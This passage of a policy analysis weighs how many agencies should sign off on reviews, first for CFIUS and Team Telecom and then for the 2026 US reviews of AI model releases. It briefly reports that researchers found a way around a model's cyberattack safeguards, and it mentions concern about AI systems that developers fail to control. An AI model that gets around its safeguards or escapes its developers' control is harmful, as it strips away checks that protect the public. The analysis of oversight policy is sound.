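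On this evidence, disagreement is probably a minor cause of delay in routine cases but a major one in a few contested cases, such as Nippon Steel's. Negotiating conditions probably explains more of the long CFIUS cases than disagreement does, and waiting for complete answers probably explains more of the long Team Telecom cases.

The committees could settle much of this by recording, for each case, when the threat assessment arrived, when the company gave its last substantial answer, when the agencies first circulated draft conditions, and when each agency signed off. The time between the last new information and the last sign-off would be a reasonable measure of how long the agencies took to agree. CFIUS would also need to record why each investigation began. GAO could probably compile averages from the case files without revealing any agency's position on a particular deal.

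The Agriculture Department's new role allows one natural comparison, since it adds a tenth agency to farm and food cases but not to others. But very few such cases reach CFIUS. Its 2025 figures list one declaration for a crop producer and no notices for any farming business, so a difference could take many years to show.

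## Whether more sign-offs make a review more careful

The usual defense of a long review by nine agencies is that nine make fewer mistakes than three would. A mistake can be a *false clearance*, which lets through something dangerous, or a *false hold*, which stops something safe. A careful review makes few false clearances while keeping false holds to an acceptable rate. The rate of false holds has to count because a committee could avoid every false clearance by stopping every deal.

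### How the errors add up

Suppose each agency spots a real danger 60 percent of the time and wrongly objects to a safe case 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that the agencies make their mistakes independently of one another. These numbers are invented, because nobody publishes real ones.

If a single objection stops a case, a danger gets past three agencies only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, so they catch 93.6 percent of dangers. All three leave a safe case alone 72.9 percent of the time, so they hold 27.1 percent of safe cases. The table extends this to other rules and shows the results for 1,000 cases, 50 of them dangerous.

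| Who must object to stop a case | Dangers caught | Safe cases held | Dangerous cases cleared (of 50) | Safe cases held (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, reviewing alone | 60% | 10% | 20 | 95 |
| Any one of three | 93.6% | 27.1% | 3.2 | 257 |
| Two of three (a majority) | 64.8% | 2.8% | 17.6 | 27 |
| Any one of nine | 99.97% | 61.3% | 0.01 | 582 |
| Three of nine | 97.5% | 5.3% | 1.3 | 50 |
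| Five of nine (a majority) | 73.3% | 0.1% | 13.3 | 1 |

If any one agency can stop a case, going from three agencies to nine prevents about three false clearances but adds about 325 false holds. If it takes three of the nine to stop a case, they catch more dangers than three agencies with a veto each, and hold a fifth as many safe cases.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models a committee of equally able members that accepts a project if enough of them approve. When more approvals are required, the committee accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. As the committee grows, the best number of required approvals also grows, but by less than the number of new members. So even if unanimity is the best rule for a committee of three, it often isn't for a committee of nine.

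With the numbers above, their formula also implies that unanimity among three agencies is the best rule only if a false clearance is at least 16 times as bad as a false hold. With nine agencies, it has to be at least about 2,080 times as bad.

Whether 2,080 is absurd depends on whether an objection delays a deal or blocks it. In CFIUS, one member's objection before day 45 leads to an investigation of up to 45 more days. Delaying a harmless deal by six weeks could well be thousands of times less serious than letting a hostile government buy a weapons supplier, but blocking the harmless deal would be harder to justify. So the model gives some support to letting one agency demand a longer review, and much less to letting one agency block approval.

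The answer also depends on what share of cases is dangerous. Sah and Stiglitz found that a committee should require more agreement when the projects before it are worse. If half of all cases were dangerous instead of 5 percent, the figure of 2,080 would fall to about 110. The FCC's planned exemption for trusted cable companies would leave Team Telecom with riskier cases on average, so a strict rule would be easier to defend there.

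Sah and Stiglitz also compared committees with hierarchies, in which each level examines only what the level below has approved. If everyone has to approve, the two make the same errors, but the hierarchy does less work because it drops a case at the first objection. A hierarchy of nine agencies would average 1.7 evaluations on a dangerous case and 6.1 on a safe one, while a committee of nine would always do nine. But the hierarchy takes longer because each agency has to wait for the one before it. CFIUS is a committee across departments and a hierarchy inside each one, so it has some of the extra work of a committee and some of the delay of a hierarchy.

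### The same arithmetic for deadlines

If each agency finishes by the deadline 95 percent of the time, and their delays are unrelated, all three members of Team Telecom would finish on time in 85.7 percent of cases. All nine members of CFIUS would do so in 63.0 percent, or 59.9 percent when the Agriculture Department joins them. For all nine to finish on time in 95 percent of cases, each would have to do so in 99.4 percent.

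A voting rule could help a lot. If two of Team Telecom's three members were enough to decide, the committee would be ready 99.3 percent of the time, assuming those two were willing to go ahead without the third.

The figures for large committees are probably too pessimistic, because delays often have a common cause. If the threat assessment arrives late or the company answers slowly, every agency falls behind. If nine agencies were always late together, all nine would still be on time in 95 percent of cases. A CFIUS agency that needs more time can also ask for an investigation, so its lateness would appear in the statistics as an investigation rather than a missed deadline.

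More agencies also need more time to talk to each other. Sah and Stiglitz note that the total time rises in proportion to the number of members if each member reports to all the others at once, and much faster if they confer in pairs. If each report takes an hour, three agencies need three hours in a joint meeting or six in pairs, while nine agencies need nine hours in a joint meeting or 72 in pairs. This is a good reason to have a lead agency circulate a single draft.

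### When agencies share the same blind spots

In theory, enough independent reviewers could make a committee almost infallible. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, compares this to building a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Engineers can do this in principle, but perfect reliability requires infinitely many parts and therefore an infinite budget.

Government reviewers' judgments are also not independent, because all of CFIUS's members read the same threat assessment and the same answers from the companies. Suppose this shared information contains no trace of the danger in 20 percent of dangerous cases, and each agency independently has a 75 percent chance of noticing the danger in the rest. Each agency still catches 60 percent of dangers overall. But three agencies now catch 78.8 percent, instead of the 93.6 percent they would catch if their judgments were fully independent,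 and nine catch 80.0 percent. The six extra agencies add only about one percentage point because none of them can spot a danger that the shared information leaves out. When 12 agencies cleared the Dubai ports deal, for example, their sign-offs could not fill the gaps that the Coast Guard had found in the intelligence.

False alarms can have a common cause too. If misleading information appears in 20 percent of safe cases, and each agency that reads it has a 50 percent chance of objecting, three agencies hold 17.5 percent of safe cases and nine hold 20.0 percent. Under these assumptions, the extra six agencies catch few additional dangers and add few false holds. If the false alarms remain independent, nine agencies still hold 61.3 percent of safe cases, so the extra six add many more false holds while catching almost no additional dangers.

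The agencies do have some information of their own, especially about the American business. Defense, for example, may be the only agency that knows a missile program depends on a certain component. If any agency can stop a case, Defense's 60 percent chance of noticing the problem is enough. Under a majority rule, Defense would also have to persuade others. Voting works well when everyone is judging the same evidence, but it can waste knowledge that only one member has. In practice, agencies on both committees can explain their concerns in writing, which reduces that risk.

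A larger committee may also make each member less thorough. If an agency expects eight others to look at a case, its staff may find it easier to skim it. Nine agencies that each catch 26 percent of dangers together catch no more than three that each catch 60 percent. No one has published a measure of how much effort agencies put into cases they do not lead.

### Whether agencies say what they think

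An agency might notice a problem and still sign. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed how something similar could happen on a jury that must be unanimous to convict. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore reason that everyone else must have seen signs of guilt, and vote with them. If several jurors think this way, they can convict someone none of them would have convicted alone. Feddersen and Pesendorfer concluded that unanimity may lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty.

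Clearing a CFIUS case requires every agency's consent, so an agency with a doubt is in a similar position to that juror. Suppose again that 5 percent of cases are dangerous and that the agencies judge independently. An agency that sees a warning sign when two others see none should put the chance of real danger at about 1 in 17. If eight others see none, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000, and signing looks reasonable. But their silence is good evidence only if they looked properly and would have spoken up, and it is very weak evidence if they were relying on each other in the same way.

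*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) reaches a more favorable conclusion about unanimity by adding two features of real trials to the model. Jurors can talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial. Under certain conditions, jurors then do best by voting as they really think, and unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

CFIUS is closer to this second model. Its members exchange analyses before anyone signs, and a deadlock goes to the President instead of producing an automatic clearance. But unlike jurors, who are mostly trying to answer the same question, departments want different things. A department could exaggerate a security concern to win a condition it wants for another reason, or withhold its consent for leverage. The Justice Department's reported practice of withholding CFIUS clearance until Team Telecom finishes had more to do with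 Team Telecom's review than with doubts about the evidence in the CFIUS review.

### What specialist agencies contribute

The most detailed public evidence comes from monitoring companies after a deal closes. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) examined five departments that monitor most of CFIUS's mitigation agreements. The departments often bring their own specialists, such as Navy engineers, Army chemists or Energy Department physicists, on company visits. Defense took several technical experts on a site visit involving the semiconductor industry. The Energy Department also consults the national laboratories, and the FBI helps vet staff and suppliers.

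A committee of economic officials would struggle to do this work. Treasury officials told GAO that before 2019 their department had only a minor role in monitoring, partly because it often lacked the expertise. However, a committee can draw on specialists' knowledge without giving their department a veto. The veto matters if the other departments would otherwise ignore the specialists' advice.

A department's seat on the committee does not guarantee that its experts do the checking. Energy Department officials said they sometimes decline to lead the monitoring of agreements in their own field because they lack the staff. They may then leave it to another agency with similar interests and more people.

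Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told a congressional commission in 2023 that CFIUS had generally been effective (*The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*). By then, Chinese companies could make few investments in American firms in fields such as advanced semiconductors and aerospace. She also said that technologies with a known military use are the easier cases, and that CFIUS has more trouble with new ones whose uses are still unclear. A good record on the easier cases is weak evidence for large committees, since a smaller one might have reached the same decisions.

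Kilcrease credits the "strenuous interagency consensus process" with keeping CFIUS within its legal mandate. The committee can be tempted to use its review of a foreign investment to fix a broader problem, such as weak protection of personal data. Because conditions also need the committee's agreement, a department that wants excessive conditions has to convince the others. Consensus can therefore prevent unnecessary conditions as well as careless clearances.

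Carefully reviewing harmless deals can also weaken security. Kilcrease argued that clearing investments from friendly countries quickly would free staff to look for risky deals that nobody had filed. Sign-off rules cannot catch the dangers in those deals unless the deals reach the committee. In 2024, CFIUS opened 76 formal inquiries into unfiled deals and requested filings in 12 cases, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. One unfiled deal, which a member of the public had reported, ended in a presidential prohibition.

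### Whether bargaining makes conditions vague

CFIUS agreements have become more detailed, according to Homeland Security officials interviewed by GAO. The officials said that older agreements had broad, simple language that was easy to comply with and to monitor, and that the added detail makes recent ones harder to monitor. According to Treasury officials, the detail partly reflects more complex deals and is meant to make the agreements easier to enforce. The evidence on CFIUS mostly contradicts the common objection that consensus produces vague conditions because vague wording is easier for everyone to accept.

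GAO read 19 agreements, too few to represent the rest. Seventeen required the company to hire people who met specific criteria, and 16 gave the government the right to enter and inspect. One agreement had a condition that an inspector can easily check. It gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer who was a US citizen with no other nationality, lived in the United States, and was eligible for a Secret clearance.

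Defense officials told GAO that a complex agreement is not always more enforceable or effective than a simple one. Some of the simplest conditions protect critical supplies. All four supply agreements in GAO's sample required the company to keep making a product and to notify the government of certain developments, such as a decision to change production. Checking that a factory still makes a part takes little work, even when the armed forces badly need that part.

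Bargaining may therefore fail in a different way, by adding conditions until every department is satisfied. That would fit Heifetz and Grotto's complaint about unnecessary conditions. They also criticize the outside auditors whom companies must often hire. A company generally needs CFIUS's approval to change auditors, so the existing one can widen its inspections at the company's expense with little fear of losing the contract. This criticism comes from the companies' lawyers, but the incentive problem they describe is plausible.

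Neither account isolates the effect of consensus. The agreements grew more detailed as relations with China worsened and as more cases involved sensitive data, so a single agency might also have written longer conditions.

### Monitoring and penalties

Even a well-written condition does little if the government does not check that the company is complying. Treasury officials told GAO that they should generally visit at least once a year, but for many agreements they visited about once every three years. Each Defense Department case officer was responsible for about 27 agreements, when the target was no more than 15. Agreements often give the agencies a fixed period to review a company's proposals, such as its choice of security officer. An overloaded agency that misses the deadline may lose its chance to object.

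Monitoring has increased since then. CFIUS made 79 site visits in fiscal 2024, up from 43 in fiscal 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Carried Out More Site Visits in FY24* (2025). That is still only about one visit for every three of the 242 agreements and sets of conditions it was monitoring at the end of 2024.

CFIUS can impose a penalty only if all its members agree, so a single holdout protects a company that may have broken its promises, whereas a holdout in a review keeps a deal from going ahead. If nine agencies judged independently and each recognized a serious breach 60 percent of the time, all nine would agree to punish it in 1 percent of cases. With three agencies, all would agree in 21.6 percent of cases.

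Real agencies discuss the evidence, so they agree far more often than that. But officials told GAO that they had trouble reaching consensus on some penalties, which strained their resources and delayed enforcement. They blamed the lack of a written process for settling disagreements, not the consensus rule. By October 2023, CFIUS had publicly reported only two penalties for breaking mitigation terms, of $1 million and $750,000. Its 2024 figures include five penalties, four of them for breaches of mitigation agreements. In August 2024, it announced a record $60 million penalty, according to the National Law Review. The consensus rule evidently does not prevent large penalties, though it may have delayed some.

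GAO recommended that the Treasury and the other members write down how they decide on penalties. By April 2025, according to GAO, the Treasury had a draft but needed the committee's consensus to adopt it. The members had more success with procedures for ending old agreements. Requests to end an agreement had typically taken many months, partly because nobody knew what evidence was enough or how to resolve disagreements. By February 2025, the committee had agreed on a written process and decided to review agreements every two years for possible termination.

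The agencies that monitor an agreement can also act without the full committee to make a company fix a problem, for example through extra training or tighter internal controls. Only a penalty needs every member's consent. This division seems sensible for minor breaches, where speed matters more than a second opinion.

### Why nobody can score the decisions

Testing whether nine agencies make better decisions than three requires knowing which decisions were wrong. When the government blocks a deal, nobody sees what the buyer would have done with the business, so wrongly blocked deals are almost impossible to count. The same problem arises when companies withdraw during a review.

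False clearances are only a little easier to find. A foreign owner may take years to misuse its access, and the victims may never notice. If intelligence agencies notice, they have good reasons to keep the misuse secret. A cleared deal that causes no trouble might have been safe all along, or the conditions placed on it might have worked. Kilcrease pointed out that little information about CFIUS's decisions is public, which makes even the committee's general direction hard to judge from outside.

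Breaches of conditions are hard to use as a substitute because CFIUS has had trouble counting them. The agencies keep records in different ways, and Treasury officials told GAO that a single breach reported by a company can turn out to be several or none. A rise in penalties is also ambiguous, since companies could be behaving worse or inspectors could be looking harder.

Repeat reviews of the same deal would help show whether more sign-offs make a review more careful, if the circumstances stayed the same. The administration changed between the two reviews of Nippon Steel's bid, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sign-offs.

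The government could run a better test by giving the same closed cases to separate teams of three and nine agencies, without telling them the original outcome. It could mix in invented cases with a known danger to measure how often each team missed something. It would take less work to record which agency first raised each concern that led to a condition, and whether any other agency had noticed it. An agency that regularly found problems the others missed would be worth including, even if it rarely objected in the end.

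## How US agencies handled AI model releases in 2026

No federal statute requires an AI developer to get approval before releasing a model. The agencies that reviewed models in 2026 therefore had no equivalent of section 721 or Team Telecom's voting rules. They worked out who had to agree while the cases were under way.

A small Commerce Department office, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already tested advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreements by May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and those with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from 2024. No law sets out the office's duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

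In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and many more officials took an interest. Transformer lists National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who runs a White House office, along with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and several White House aides. By mid-May, their disagreements over what to do and preparations for a summit in China were holding up any federal response, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

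### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order on June 2. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a review process. The NSA is the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA is part of Homeland Security. They must consult Cairncross, the Commerce institute that houses the testing center, and the President's science adviser.

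The process starts with classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense. A model that passes a threshold counts as a *covered frontier model*. The NSA Director sets the threshold after consulting Cairncross, the science adviser, the CISA Director and other Defense officials. The Treasury and Commerce are not listed among those to be consulted, although the Treasury helps design the process and Commerce has the testing center.

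The three agencies must also design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

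Under the order, the NSA Director must consult others on the threshold but does not need their agreement. If CISA thinks the threshold is too high, the Director has to hear the objection but can overrule it. The order does not require a vote or a record of the dissent, and it provides no procedure for taking the dissent to the President. In CFIUS, an objection like this would keep a case open.

The order is vaguer about individual models. It has developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model is covered, but doesn't name the official who answers them. It also gives no one the authority to decide whether developers can release a model, which is the decision they care about most. The section on model releases says that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. On paper, then, the government's 30 days end without a clearance for any agency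 to sign.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners. Several news reports, including one by The Record, place it before the public release, but the order sets no limit on the time between the two releases. A developer could stay within the 30 days and still wait much longer to sell its model to the public. Even so, the period is short compared with Team Telecom's 210 days.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provides no new money and does not define a covered frontier model. It also warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

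### How 90 days became 30

The White House planned a signing ceremony for May 21 but postponed it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The seven-page draft that Trump declined to sign let developers give the government access for up to 90 days (PPC Land, 2026). Like the order he later signed, the draft left the threshold decision to the NSA Director, in consultation with the same officials, and disclaimed mandatory licensing.

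Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks reportedly opposed parts of the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. Some critics worried that 90 days would delay products or stop companies from giving their models to allied governments for testing. Others questioned the Treasury's expertise in evaluating AI. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

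Twelve days later, Trump signed the order. According to LaCasse, the only significant change from the draft was the shorter window. The Record reports that industry leaders had pressed for 14 days. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured both the 30 days and the voluntary status, while others in the discussions wanted a mandatory process. The May draft was already voluntary, so Sacks probably defended that status rather than winning it in the final round.

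CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the 30 days a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. He said the order was meant only for models with a large jump in cyber abilities, not for every new version. These accounts don't connect 90, 30 or 14 days to how long the tests take. The number seems to have come from bargaining between people who wanted more scrutiny and people who wanted faster releases.

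### Fable 5, June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. A second version of the model, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers all helped the company look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

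Three days after the release, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a directive signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. It required the company to get an export licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon had raised its concerns with Bessent, although the Treasury does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic said the Commerce letter gave no details of the concern.

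Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new filter to block the technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter stops the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Commerce's testing center evaluated both the old and new safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

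Anthropic also had to agree to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* presents these commitments as the reason Commerce dropped the licence requirement. They are much like CFIUS mitigation, except that Anthropic negotiated them when its product was already off the market.

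Commerce did not need another department's signature on the directive. It relied on export control law, in what Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a novel use of that law. Commerce had long told companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. The June 2 order did not prevent the directive, because its disclaimer says only that the order itself creates no licensing power, and a later section leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

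The restriction may have been a false hold. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, and it says that researchers at the testing center considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company has an interest in this account, and the center has not published its own. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. That history may have made officials quicker to act, though two weeks later they also asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

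Whatever the merits, the case shows a risk of involving several agencies without a recorded sign-off. Government testers had seen Fable 5 before the launch, but their work did not bind Commerce. Anthropic had no equivalent of the safe harbor that a company gets when it clears CFIUS.

### GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9

OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. Two White House offices, Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported on June 25. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Officials worried about the model's cyber abilities, which a source compared to those of Mythos.

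OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began the next day. OpenAI said that it had told the government which partners were taking part and would keep testing the model during the preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

Commerce was also involved. Lutnick talked to Altman on June 24 and, according to a source, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote in a post quoted by the Center for AI Safety that officials had examined and approved the model with the company's help, partly to ensure "alignment across the US Government". Neither the June 2 order nor the export rules Commerce had used required such agreement. Lutnick seems to have wanted something close to consensus anyway, but he did not say which agencies had to take part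 or what would happen if one refused.

The testing center examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That night, OpenAI announced the public launch, which took place on July 9.

The White House rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. This was legally correct, because OpenAI had agreed to a request. But the request came less than two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw a similar product, and OpenAI must have known that Commerce could do the same to it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*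 argues that for this reason the process is voluntary in name only. The think tank firmly opposes the Trump administration, but the argument doesn't depend on its politics. However, OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic directive, so fear cannot fully explain its cooperation.

### How much of the wait came from needing agreement

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
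| Who restricted it | the Commerce Department, by directive | two White House offices, by request |
| Wait begins | June 12 | June 26 |
| Who could use it during the wait | nobody | a small group of partners |
| Restriction ends | June 30 (18 days) | July 7 (11 days) |
| Public access | July 1 (19 days) | July 9 (13 days) |
| Who tested it during the wait | Commerce's testing center | Commerce's testing center |
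| Other offices reported to be involved | the Treasury, two White House offices, national security agencies | Commerce's leadership |

Both waits were shorter than the 30 days CFIUS takes to review a short declaration. This is weak evidence that several agencies can agree quickly on an AI model, because Cabinet secretaries handled the two cases personally and could not do that for dozens of models a year. The agencies had also seen Fable 5 before its launch, and the White House had already been able to preview GPT-5.6's abilities. The 13 days therefore cover only the delay to the public release, and the whole review must have taken longer.

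It is not known how much of each wait was spent reaching agreement. Anthropic's 18 days also included studying Amazon's report, training and testing a new filter, and negotiating commitments. Any of these could have been the slowest step. Nobody has published the date the center finished its tests. If it was June 20, for example, the remaining ten days would suggest negotiation or disagreement among officials. OpenAI's wait was about as long as Altman had predicted at the start, which suggests that no serious dispute prolonged it.

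According to Axios, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Their dispute grew worse after the Anthropic directive. But no one has reported that it lengthened either wait, and agencies that disagree about who should lead can still fully agree about a particular model.

Disagreement among officials more clearly delayed the executive order than the release of either model. In mid-May, they were still arguing about how to respond to an April announcement, and the signing was postponed again on May 21.

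### The August framework

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Three days later, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House decided not to publish it, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

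Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people with knowledge of the meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*) that it covers closed models, which only their developers can distribute, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said it does not clearly define either term. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that limits employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

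Various administration officials take part in the review, and no single office or agency runs it. It is not known whether all of them must agree. They might only advise the NSA Director, as the order provides for the threshold, or each might be able to hold up a model in practice. With nine agencies and the hypothetical error rates used earlier, letting each agency hold up a model would stop about 61 percent of safe models, while an advisory review might stop very few, so whether all must agree matters more than how many officials take part.

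The definition could also draw in more agencies. The June 2 order is about cyber abilities, on which the NSA and CISA are the obvious experts. But "national security risks" could include, for example, help with biological weapons, which would give other departments a good reason to ask for a say.

The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part in the program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

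The secrecy continued through the fall. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered and the sharing of models with foreign governments as unknowns. Around the end of that month, Cairncross's office declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

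Very little information is available about later reviews. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, but did not say for how long. The companies and agencies do not appear to have published the length of any review under the August framework, so outsiders cannot check whether agencies keep to the 30-day limit, or whether reviews usually take the full 30 days, as CFIUS reviews take their full 45.

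In September, OpenAI and Anthropic would not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to new models, according to reports cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). This may have been a side effect of the framework, one that critics of the May draft had worried about. The cause is unclear because the framework's rules on foreign governments are secret.

### The testing center and the White House

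The director of the office that tested both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 lost the job in April, within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The office's $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Administration officials told the office to stop publishing its model reviews while the agencies put the order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By October, the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

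That month, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Office of Science and Technology Policy head Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A Commerce official instead described cooperation, saying Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the center.

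In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The center is still part of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the President could bring it more influence and money.

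The change could speed up reviews, because the people who run the tests would report to the same offices that ask companies to wait. It would also remove a check on those offices. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to wait, and when the center tested GPT-5.6, it could in principle have told them that their worries were exaggerated or that they had missed something. Staff who report to those offices would find that harder to do, even if just as many agencies sign off.

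Trump added another coordinator in October by making Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies that assess the danger from AI and is also responsible for keeping the United States ahead in the technology, whereas the Director has no policy role in CFIUS.

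## Setting sign-off rules for an AI release review

Several proposals in Congress would replace the improvised reviews of 2026 with fixed rules, and an early one suggested CFIUS as a possible model. In a US Senate (2024) letter, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed that developers of the most advanced models obtain a licence before release. Low-risk models could be released as open source, and riskier ones only to vetted customers. The senators listed four bodies that might grant the licences: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency committee modeled on CFIUS.

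That December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which died when that Congress ended. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, from Senator King's office, described the bill's evaluations as "similar to CFIUS". As in CFIUS, a company would file a notice and the government would have 90 days to review the model, but a single Under Secretary of Commerce would decide instead of a committee.

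Later proposals have mostly followed the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main bills of December 2026 would all create a regulator in Commerce with the power to block dangerous models. The advocacy group ControlAI still lists a "CFIUS-like" body as one option.

### Whether to require a sign-off at all

Some critics oppose any government sign-off. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that if developers need officials' approval before they can earn revenue from a model, the officials can extract concessions. They might first ask for guardrails against cyber weapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. In China, Loesel writes, a registration scheme for algorithms became a licensing system within a few years, and regulators now withhold approval from models that fail an ideological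 test. Loesel would keep the voluntary testing that Commerce's center already does.

A law can guard against this by limiting what the agencies may test for. The 2024 bill would have barred the Under Secretary from requiring tests for risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber ones. But a short list can leave out real dangers. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) urged the senators to cover AI systems that their own developers fail to control. Adding that risk would make the review more useful but also give officials more to bargain over.

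Loesel wrote a month before the Fable 5 shutdown, from which voluntary testing did not protect Anthropic. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Loesel. Because a rival company's private report set off the shutdown, Rasser thinks the present system is more open to capture than a permanent agency with written rules would be.

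Some developers also want government oversight. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called days before the shutdown for a government power to block models that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protection against political favoritism. OpenAI, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, asks for independent oversight and for decisions by representative government. These companies' support is more credible because they would have to wait for the reviews, but they can also withstand a long review more easily than a new competitor can.

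### Who decides and who advises

A committee of equals brings in the most knowledge, but no single member is responsible for its mistakes. A single department can move faster. Commerce already has the testing center, but its Secretary can replace the center's leaders at will. Rasser would therefore turn the center into an independent agency whose leaders serve fixed, staggered terms.

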